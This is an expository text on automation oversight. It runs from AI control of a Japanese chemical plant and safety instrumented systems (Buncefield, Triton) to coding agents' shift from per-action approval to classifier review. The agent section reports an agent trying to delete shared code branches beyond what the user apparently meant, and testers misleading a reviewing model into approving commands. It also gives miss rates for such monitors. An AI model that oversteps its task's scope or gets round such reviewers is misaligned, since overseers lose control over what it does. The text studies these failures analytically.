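Some loops stayed manual for decades. At a JSR chemical plant in Japan, operators set certain valves on a distillation column by hand because sudden rain or snow upset the process too much for PID or model-based control. They had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible.

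In early 2022 Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system set those valves for 35 days. The system used *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error. It learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data, where its errors did no harm. The engineers then compared its choices with past operating records and gave it live data, and experienced operators judged whether its instructions made sense. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. The existing *interlocks*, which block unsafe actions, stayed in place, and the companies planned what staff would do if the AI failed.

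The companies reported that all the product met its specifications and that "basically, no human intervention was required" beyond monitoring. They called the trial a world first, based on Yokogawa's own survey. The trial shows that such a system can run a difficult part of a real plant for weeks, but the announcement included neither a count of interventions nor a measured comparison with the operators' performance. Thirty-five days is also too short to learn much about rare faults, and the companies did not report testing the system in a start-up like the one at Texas City.

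A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the AI at a chemical plant, and compared the plant's steam use before and after. In 2025 Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco said that several AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant with less energy. A customer that keeps a system running after a trial presumably finds it useful, which is better evidence than the trial alone. But these claims come from the seller and its customers, who don't have to publish failures.

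*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes more modest uses of AI in current practice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with an Australian agency and seven others from the US and partner countries. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment. On the plant floor, the guidance mostly describes predictive models that spot unusual readings, forecast maintenance or recommend actions to an operator. It places large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mainly in business offices, where they work on data exported from the plant.

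In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", citing safety and delays. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators to be able to switch AI features off.

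A person can't approve every valve movement in a fast loop, so following that advice strictly would rule out much of what AI control is for. The JSR trial, for example, used supervisory control. Owners could keep a person in the loop by having the AI only suggest set points, an option Yokogawa also offers, but an operator would still need time to consider each suggestion.

CISA and its partners also warn that AI can generate false alarms, adding to the load that the alarm standards were meant to reduce. In their example of a maintenance system, they therefore require false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for the operator to act. They suggest training staff to catch errors that the AI misses by checking its output against other sensors or their own senses. Staff at Texas City could have used the glass gauge for this kind of check if someone had cleaned it.

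Operators who take back manual control also need the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. JSR's production manager said that plants were short of people to replace their ageing experts, and the companies said one safety benefit was that experienced operators no longer had to control the plant manually around the clock. The guidance recommends training to maintain manual skills, and BP had cut spending of this kind.

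## Safety instrumented systems: a shutdown layer separate from plant control

The tower that overflowed at Texas City in 2005 had no automatic device to stop the flow. The usual safeguard is a *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It works alongside the *basic process control system*, which keeps the plant at its set points in normal operation. The safety system can act even if an operator has misread the screens or is busy with alarms. Plant engineers automated this decision because people could not be relied on to make it in time, whereas exchanges automated mainly for speed and airlines cut crews to save money.

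### How a trip works

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use a storage tank as their example. The ordinary control system fills the tank through a control valve. If that valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank may overflow. The safety system therefore has its own level sensor, its own computer (the *logic solver*) and its own shutdown valve. In a typical design, an emergency shutdown, or *trip*, happens in this order:

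1. The level rises past its normal range and reaches a preset trip point, say 95% of the tank.
2. The logic solver registers this and cuts the power that holds the shutdown valve open.
3. A spring closes the valve, and the flow stops.
4. The valve stays shut until a person resets the system.

A power cut also closes the valve, so one common fault leads to a safe state. The system trips without human approval, but people choose the trip point in advance, can usually stop the plant themselves with a separate button, and decide when to restart.

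This arrangement works only if stopping is safe. A petrol tank can sit indefinitely with its inlet closed, but shutdowns that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If several units shut down at once and send their gas to the same flare, they can overload it. Trading firms had a similar problem in the Flash Crash, when many automatic limits that were sensible on their own stopped trading at the same time.

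### What the standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both exempt a plant's ordinary control system from the strict safety requirements only if the safety system is independent of it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511, from 2003, which spells out what independence involves:

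- A failure in the control system must not stop the safety system from working, although the two may exchange information.
- The two systems should not share a device if its failure would both cause an emergency and weaken the protection. A designer who wants to share one has to show that the overall risk is acceptable.
- Designers must look for causes that could defeat several protections together, such as deposits that plug both a sensor and a relief valve.
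- A control system that does not meet the standard can count for less than a tenfold reduction in risk.

If the control system and the safety system share a level sensor, one fault can cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. Suppose the sensor sticks at 45%. The controller keeps filling the tank, and the logic solver doesn't trip because the reading stays below its trip point.

A second edition, which Britain adopted as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), has replaced the 2003 text. Manufacturers now sell products that combine control and safety functions. The 61508 Association (2017), a British industry group, cautioned that closer integration may undermine the separation the standard calls for, and wrote guidance to help buyers judge such products. A combined system can be convenient to run, but its owner has to find out which parts the two functions share.

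### Safety integrity levels

A fault in a control valve usually shows up quickly because the process drifts off target. A shutdown valve that has jammed open can go unnoticed until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. Engineers therefore rate safety systems by their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system does not work when it is needed. The standard divides this probability into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

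| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A company chooses a level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the safety system to how often it will accept one. If a tank would overflow once in 10 years and the company will accept one overflow in 5,000 years, the safety system must make overflows 500 times less frequent, which requires SIL 2. Under the standard, companies should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Changing the process or adding another kind of protection is better.

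To earn a level, the 2003 edition requires a minimum number of spare devices as well as a good calculated probability, since the assumptions behind the calculation may be wrong. If a company wants to use a general-purpose programmable logic solver at SIL 2 because it has worked well elsewhere, an assessment must show, among other things, that the solver does not use artificial intelligence. The AI trial at the JSR chemical plant in Japan had a similar division of labour, with AI moving the valves while the existing interlocks stayed in place.

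### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Take a single *channel*, meaning one sensor, one logic solver and one valve. Let λ be the rate at which it develops dangerous faults that nobody detects, and τ the time between the *proof tests* that would reveal them. The simplified formula is:

*probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2*

The division by two is there because a fault can begin at any time between tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. With one dangerous undetected fault per million hours and a yearly test:

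- λτ = 0.000001 × 8,760 hours = 0.00876
- 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The channel fails on about one demand in 230, which is within the SIL 2 range. Testing every six months would halve that probability. Such a channel develops a dangerous hidden fault about once in 114 years, so the staff who look after it may never see one and can easily come to regard the test as a formality.

Companies can add channels and let them vote. Lundteigen and Rausand give formulas for several arrangements, on the assumption that the channels are identical and fail independently:

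| Arrangement | Formula | Probability of failure on demand | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ ÷ 2 | 0.0044 | One false reading stops the plant |
| Either of two | (λτ)² ÷ 3 | 0.000026 | About twice as many as with one |
| Both of two | λτ | 0.0088 | Rare |
| Any two of three | (λτ)² | 0.000077 | Rare |

Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise because one faulty channel can neither shut down the plant nor prevent a necessary shutdown. A plant's protection has to keep working when sensors disagree, unlike Boeing's revised MCAS, which can switch itself off when its two sensors disagree.

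### Common-cause failure

The assumption of independence is too generous. A technician may miscalibrate all three sensors in the same way, or the same cold weather may freeze them. This is a *common-cause failure*, one fault that disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Engineers usually represent it with β, the fraction of failures that affect all the channels together:

*probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ ÷ 2*

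If β is 5%:

- Separate failures contribute (0.95 × 0.00876)² ≈ 0.00007.
- Common-cause failures contribute 0.05 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00022.
- The total is about 0.0003, or one demand in 3,500.

Voting has made the system about 15 times more reliable than one channel, compared with 57 times if the channels were fully independent. Common-cause failures account for about three-quarters of the remaining risk, and a fourth identical channel would barely reduce them. The company would gain more from using a different type of sensor, or from having a different technician test each one.

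The value of β matters a great deal, but the oil and gas industry long had little data on it. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested values of 11–20% for different types of equipment. A 2013 industry handbook had used 5–7%. For process sensors, the figure rose from 6% to 15%. At 15%, the voted system in the example fails on about 0.0007 of demands, more than twice the earlier estimate.

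Six installations are too few to determine the right value for any particular plant, and the results ranged from no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment at some installations to a great many at others. But the older values came largely from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, so the study gives good reason to suspect that many calculations have been too optimistic.

The 61508 Association (2024) gives fuller formulas from IEC 61508, which also account for repair time and the faults that a system's own diagnostics detect. If there are no such faults and repairs are instant, the fuller formula for two-out-of-three voting reduces to the one above. Faults that a test does not reveal are harder to include, as are design errors and other systematic failures, and Lundteigen lists them separately. If an engineer enters the wrong trip point, for example, three healthy channels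 will all act too late.

Plants also tend to use voting for their sensors but not their valves. The failure probabilities of the sensors, logic solver and valves add up, because the trip fails if any one of these stages fails. If three voted sensors (0.0003) control a single valve with the failure rate used above (0.0044), the total is about 0.0047 even with a perfect logic solver, so the extra sensors contribute very little.

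### Adding up the layers

A plant does not rely on the safety system alone. Its *layers of protection* include ordinary control, alarms that prompt an operator to act, the safety instrumented system, mechanical devices such as relief valves, and walls that contain a spill. Engineers estimate the combined risk by multiplying:

*accidents per year = causes per year × chance that the operator fails to respond × probability of failure on demand*

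Suppose a tank starts to overfill once a decade. That is close to the lowest failure rate the 2003 standard allows for a control system that does not meet the standard, which is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. Assume also, purely for illustration, that an operator who receives an alarm fails to stop the filling one time in 10, and that the company will accept one overflow per 100,000 years.

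| Safety system | Overflows per 100,000 years, with no operator response | Overflows per 100,000 years, with operator response |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 44 | 4.4 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 5% | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 15% | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Two-out-of-three sensors with one valve | 47 | 4.7 |

Only full two-out-of-three voting combined with an operator meets the target of one. The operator reduces the risk tenfold in every row, and so is still valuable in a plant with an automatic shutdown system.

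The operator deserves that credit only if the alarm works independently of whatever started the overfill. Otherwise, multiplying the figures for the two failures can make the plant look much safer than it is. If the tank is overfilling because its gauge has stuck, and the alarm uses the same gauge, the alarm won't sound. The voted system with a β of 5% would then allow 2.9 overflows instead of 0.29 and miss the target.

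### Why companies pay for it

A safety instrumented system makes no product and stops production each time it acts, but companies buy one partly because of the law. In Britain, operators of major hazard sites must show they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE, the national safety regulator, treats the British version of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells assessors to look in a site's safety report for the measures in that standard or an equivalent, which can be a company's own. The company has some choice of method, but it needs a good argument for doing less. In the United States, federal rules require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice.

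Insurers also have a motive to ask for such systems, because they pay for much of the damage from a fire or explosion. Their contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to judge how often they insist. Owners have a motive too, since they can lose the plant and the people who work there. BP lost far more money at Texas City than a large number of level switches would have cost.

False trips count against the system. An unnecessary shutdown loses production, and the restart that follows can be dangerous, as it was at Texas City. The 2003 standard requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips. Suppose each sensor falsely reads high once in 20 years, and each shutdown costs $500,000:

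- With one sensor, false trips cost an average of $500,000 ÷ 20 = $25,000 a year.
- If either of two sensors can stop the plant, they cost about $50,000.
- With two-out-of-three voting, two sensors have to give false readings at the same time. The cost is close to zero if staff repair faults promptly and common causes are rare.

A manager who cares only about production therefore has a reason to buy the third sensor, and three sensors also make the plant safer than one would. This supports the view that firms will pay for control when it also protects revenue. The commercial case for a proof test is weaker, because the test takes time and usually finds no fault.

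### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had a separate high-level switch designed to close the inlet valves automatically, but a tank there overflowed on 11 December 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, when the neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet.

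Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres and had been receiving petrol since the previous evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05 am | The tank's gauge sticks. The displayed level stops rising while the tank continues to fill. |
| By 5:37 am | Petrol starts to overflow. The high-level switch has not closed the valves or sounded its alarm. |
| 6:01 am | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignites the vapour. |

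The staff had about two and a half hours to notice the stuck gauge, which was more than enough time to act. But the supervisors relied on the gauge's three level alarms to control filling, and all three used the same stuck reading. A single screen showed the tanks in overlapping windows, with Tank 912's at or near the back. In terms of the earlier calculation, the stuck gauge had removed both ordinary control and most of the operator's chance to respond.

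The depot also received petrol through pipelines that its supervisors did not control. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, advises setting alarm levels according to the pumping rate. If an alarm sounds when a tank has 100 cubic metres of space left, staff have about 11 minutes before it fills at the lower rate, but less than seven at the higher one.

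### A test that disabled the switch

The tank's original high-level switch, from the early 1980s, was of a type that staff could not check, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In July 2004 the depot fitted a new switch with a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. After a test, the lever had to go back to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working.

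The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, which installed the switch, apparently thought it only prevented tampering and left it off. After each of the depot's periodic tests, the lever could therefore stay in the lower position or fall into it, which disabled the switch. Tank 912 did not need this position, which existed only so that the same model could detect low levels in other tanks. TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping.

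The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, so they would have looked like two independent protections on an equipment diagram. But the same contractor, Motherwell, maintained both, and the same managers failed to follow up on faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and Motherwell never properly identified the cause. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Staff used an alarm clock to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full.

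The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled, and that each problem made the other device more important. Managers did not consider the two problems together. A β value based on sensor failures would not have included this common cause, because it lay in how the company and its contractors ran the site.

### Bypasses and missed tests

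Buncefield also shows that a site may run for months without working protection. By early April 2004, staff knew that Tank 912's old switch did not work, but the tank stayed in use and the replacement did not arrive until 1 July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had earlier operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the probability of failure on demand is also the average fraction of time for which the protection is unavailable. This makes it possible to compare such gaps with the earlier calculations:

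- The single channel's 0.0044 corresponds to about 38 hours a year. Nine months without protection would use up roughly 170 years of that allowance.
- The voted system's 0.0003 corresponds to about 2.5 hours a year. If staff bypass it for one 12-hour shift each year, they add 12 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0014, almost five times the calculated figure.
- If staff skip every second yearly test, the single channel's probability doubles to 0.0088. The voted system's rises to about 0.0007.

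Small lapses in maintenance can therefore outweigh an expensive improvement in design. To prevent such lapses, the 2003 standard requires keys or passwords for bypass switches, a warning to the operator during a bypass, and written procedures for proof tests. If a plant keeps running while its only protection against a hazard is out of action, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as that protection did. If the repair takes longer than the safety calculation assumed, the company must bring the process to a safe state.

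The depot shows that a company can have a separate safety system, test it, pass independent audits and still have no protection. The auditors had checked whether management systems existed, but not whether staff used them or whether they worked. One site cannot show how common such lapses are, and investigations after disasters tend to find poor maintenance.

### After Buncefield

In 2010 a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs. TAV and Motherwell were each fined only £1,000, which can't have done much to deter other suppliers. The judge attributed the failings more to "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety" than to cost-cutting, which he noted was not a major part of the prosecution's case.

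Commercial pressure still played some part. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and staff gave priority to two of the pipelines because they feared a financial penalty if the flow slowed. Supervisors worked up to 84 hours in seven days. But they resisted hiring another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay, so the pressure did not come only from managers trying to save money.

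The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board demanded automatic shut-off fully independent of the tank gauge, with maintenance and proof tests to the British version of IEC 61511, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*. Nine of the first ten recommendations in the board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) concern high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks. Companies and regulators then agreed to upgrade Britain's large petrol storage sites. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined how sites had calculated the risk of overfilling.

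The separate switch and the international standard both existed before the explosion. The disaster led regulators to demand that sites install and maintain a known control properly. An inquiry into BP's refineries after Texas City had reached much the same conclusion, recommending overfill protection that was independent of normal monitoring and did not rely on an operator responding to alarms.

### Triton, 2017

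The formulas for hidden failures assume that equipment fails by chance, so they leave out sabotage. In 2017, attackers broke into the computer network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malicious software, now known as Triton, to interfere with its safety controllers. The software could have let them alter or disable the protection. Some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

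The plant went to a safe state when its controllers malfunctioned, as a well-designed plant should. But the attackers probably did not intend that shutdown, and a more careful attack might have left the plant running without protection. The attackers could then have waited for an emergency, or tried to cause one through the ordinary control system.

An attacker can also target all three voting channels at once if they run the same software, so the β that engineers estimate from accidental faults is a poor guide to this risk. Engineers also cannot multiply the chance of an emergency by the chance that the protection fails, because one attacker may cause both. Physically separating the control and shutdown systems is not enough if an attacker can reach both through the same network or with one engineer's stolen password. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added cybersecurity requirements before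 the attack became public.

Some older protections are less exposed. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure lifts it, and nobody can reprogram it remotely. The 2003 standard also generally requires an emergency stop that works without the logic solver. At Buncefield, the control screens showed a red stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

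## AI agents since 2025: from approving each action to monitoring

The first widely used AI agents stopped for permission many times a day, unlike a plant's shutdown system, which acts without waiting for anyone. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from *coding agents*, which write and change software. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did, according to Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). During 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began handing most approvals to a second AI model.

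### How an agent works through a task

A coding agent consists of a large language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions on a computer. Suppose a developer types, "The checkout page rejects valid postcodes. Fix it." The agent might work through the task like this:

1. The model processes the request and outputs a *tool call*, an instruction such as "search the project for 'postcode'".
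2. The program runs the search and gives the model the results.
3. The model outputs further calls to open a file and change a line.
4. The program runs the project's tests. If one fails, the model receives the error message and proposes another change.
5. When the tests pass, the model writes a summary and the loop ends.

In an approval step, the program displays the command proposed in a tool call and waits for the developer to approve it before executing it. This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

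Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally required approval for every file change and command. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had a setting that let it edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without approval. It needed approval to change files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's documentation. Programmers call such a restricted area a *sandbox*. It is an automatic limit, because the computer blocks any action outside the boundary regardless of what the model outputs.

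Developers can't replace this check by reading the finished code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code.

### From asking first to automatic review

Users could avoid the prompts from early on. Claude Code had an option to skip all permission checks, and Codex had a "Full Access" mode. Users could also write rules that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic and OpenAI both found people allowing any command that starts a Python program, which can do almost anything on a computer. Approval was still the default, but by the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

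The companies then offered a middle course:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases "auto mode" for Claude Code as a preview for Team customers |
| Late April | OpenAI releases "Auto-review" for Codex |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
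| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which Claude Code can search files and edit the project without review, while a second model, called a *classifier*, allows or blocks riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass re-examines them.

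In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode should block this and return the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the handback comes when the agent has already run into trouble.

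Codex follows a similar plan. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, traced 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

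With manual approval, those 720 actions would have interrupted someone. The sandbox saved people from far more decisions than the reviewing model did, because it handled 93% of the actions without anyone having to judge them.

A pre-trade risk control compares an order with a numerical limit, but these reviewing models have to interpret what the user wanted. This lets them catch dangers that nobody listed in advance, but they can misjudge. In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review offers no guarantees, since testers had misled it into approving commands.

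### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in those from August 2026. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they objected more often when they had something substantial to judge.

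To measure attention directly, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
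|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, a gain of less than one percentage point. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much as Bainbridge would have expected of people watching a display that rarely changes.

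Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers had no code at risk. Developers protecting their employer's database might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

If auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands, it reduces the risk about ninefold. A plant's safety equipment must reduce risk at least tenfold to meet even the lowest safety integrity level.

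Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Independent researchers have found similar inattention. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing the danger was evidently not enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and people may misreport their own habits, though few would exaggerate their carelessness.

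Setting rules in advance, instead of approving each action, is hard for ordinary users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. In process plants, trained engineers calculate the trip points and others check the work, whereas a developer may write a rule in a few seconds to dismiss a prompt. From their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

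### What users do instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by monitoring them instead of approving each action. It analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, it measured *turns*, the stretches of work from a user's message until the agent next stops.

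| Measure | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. So most people were still giving the agent small tasks, while a few let it work alone for much longer.

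The rise in interruptions is Anthropic's best evidence that users keep watching. But the study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, and they may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users most often interrupted an agent to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented one. Frequent interruptions therefore show that users are steering the work, but not necessarily that they are guarding against harm.

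*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, with no clear change over time. They much more often let the agent finish and then objected, which they did after about 46% of prompts. Objecting afterward usually works for code, because a developer can restore the previous version, but it is too late if the agent has deleted a database or emailed a customer.

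In auto mode, an approved command runs at once, so the user has no time to veto it and can influence only what the agent does next. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 similar calls would include about four irreversible actions.

Human involvement was also lower in harder work. People appeared to take some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a *compiler*, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It used its own model to make these estimates, and the model tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

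### The cost of a reviewer

McKinsey estimated that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service AI agent, while *tokens*, the units of text by which AI companies charge, made up 20–25%. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites the estimate in a commentary for The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*.

Suppose each conversation costs $1.00 to run, with 72 cents for oversight, 23 cents for tokens and five cents for everything else:

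- If the price of tokens halves, the bank saves 11.5 cents.
- If people review half as many conversations, it saves 36 cents.
- If tokens become cheaper and reviewing does not, oversight rises from 72% of the cost to about 81%.

A manager looking for savings would start with the reviewers, whose share of the cost would grow if AI became cheaper. By comparison, the second pilot in the earlier airline example accounted for only about 3% of a flight's operating cost. The McKinsey figure calls for caution because Pan does not explain how the consultants reached it, how many conversations people checked or how long each check took. It also covers only running costs, not the bank's losses if an unchecked agent made a costly mistake. Pan wants banks to keep human review for decisions that are risky or hard to reverse.

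For coding agents, delay matters as much as wages. If a developer spent 10 seconds on each of the 720 prompts in OpenAI's example, reading them would take two hours. Spending 30 seconds on each, to allow some thought, would take six hours. The agent would also have to wait whenever the developer was away. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). However, teams that adopted it may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software.

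But commercial pressure also favored keeping some control over agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, whose colleagues hated approving prompts but whose company considered skipping permissions altogether too great a security and legal risk. He had started building a tool to send sensitive actions to a person, but dropped it when auto mode arrived. He now runs three or four sessions at once and still reviews actions that affect other teams. The seller chose this customer story, so it can't show how common such cases are, but it does show a buyer refusing an uncontrolled agent and a supplier responding with a control that also saved time. Anthropic absorbed part of the expense in August, when it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier's extra tokens.

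### Whether to support the overseer or replace the approval step

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and attention to AI agents, arguing that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue a goal while also judging an agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

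Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may train later models on users' approvals, a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge described. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, and users would then review the next round even less carefully.

They propose several remedies:

- Users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
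- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the related changes together.
- Employers plant known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, and give those who miss them a break or more training.
- Reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and do not stand to gain from approving it.

The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that someone using a search engine judges a page, whereas someone using an agent authorises actions while a plan is still unfolding. It also argues against relying on better explanations to solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong and tired people rarely study them.

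The evidence for short-term fatigue is strong, and Anthropic's planted-command test adds to it. It is plausible that using agents also gradually erodes a developer's ability to oversee them, but the evidence is weaker, since much of it concerns other kinds of automation or people writing with chatbots. Nobody has yet followed a large group of developers for years to see whether their judgement declines.

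Anthropic draws a different lesson from the same weakness. It advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks the test should be whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic benefits commercially from that advice, but its critics don't defend constant approval prompts either. The two sides disagree about how much to invest in keeping people able to intervene. A company that relies on a classifier to approve routine actions still needs someone who can handle the cases the classifier passes back.

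### Trading agents and the checks they inherit

AI agents have also reached stock trading, where firms removed people from individual decisions long ago. *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance* (Bonabi, 2026) describes three products from retail brokers. Robinhood offers accounts for agents, eToro lets customers create AI-powered portfolios through conversation, and ThinkMarkets lets customers place orders in ordinary language. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

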